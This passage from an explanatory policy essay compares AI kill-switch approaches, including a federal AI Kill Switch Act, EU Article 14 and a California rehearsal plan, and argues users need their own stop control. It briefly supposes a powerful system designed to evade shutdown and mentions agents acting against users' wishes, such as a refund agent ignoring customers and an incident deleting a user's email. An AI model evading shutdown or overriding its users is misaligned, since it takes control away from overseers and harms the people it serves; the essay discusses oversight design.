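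Cutting the electricity is the obvious last resort, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. They would first have to find the right machines, and data centres have backup power, which kept some running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. If a company refused to cooperate, the government would realistically have to go through the courts. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The federal bill partly addresses this by making companies maintain the switch in advance and letting the government inspect it after an order. But it doesn't require a rehearsal, which is the part of California's plan most worth copying.

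Even a rehearsed switch might not stop a system that is trying to avoid it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that powerful systems run across many computers, and that researchers don't know whether people could stop one designed to evade them. Some critics think the switch itself is the danger, as in the title of Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen's Washington Examiner op-ed, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). For example, a hacker who stole access to the switch could turn off the AI that hospitals or banks rely on, all at once. That risk is a good reason to require two people to use the switch and to have a backup ready. It is a weaker reason to have no switch, because companies can already turn off their own servers, and a hacker could attack those controls today.

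### What the user loses

The two strategies give control to different people. Article 14 gives the stop button to a person appointed by the organisation that uses the AI. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the switch to the company behind the model, and the state can order the company to use it. The furniture shop's manager has no part in that decision. If the Secretary orders a shutdown of the model her refund agents use, the company must notify her if practicable, but only the company can appeal. The bill provides no compensation for her if the order was a mistake.

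She would also have to deal with the unfinished refunds. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. For the shop, a second model or a few trained staff might be enough. A hospital would need more. The bill would require the Secretary to consider moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version before cutting them off.

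Some transfer of control is justified. The shop can't see that the same model is misbehaving for 10,000 of the company's other customers, and it has little reason to stop an agent that harms only strangers. Only the company or a government can deal with an emergency on that scale. But neither is likely to notice a refund agent that ignores polite customers, and neither would have saved Yue's email in the three minutes she spent typing. Users therefore have to be able to stop those agents themselves.

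A small addition to the bill could help her. To comply with the bill, a company would already have to build a way to suspend a single account's access to the model. Congress could require the company to give the account's owner the same control.
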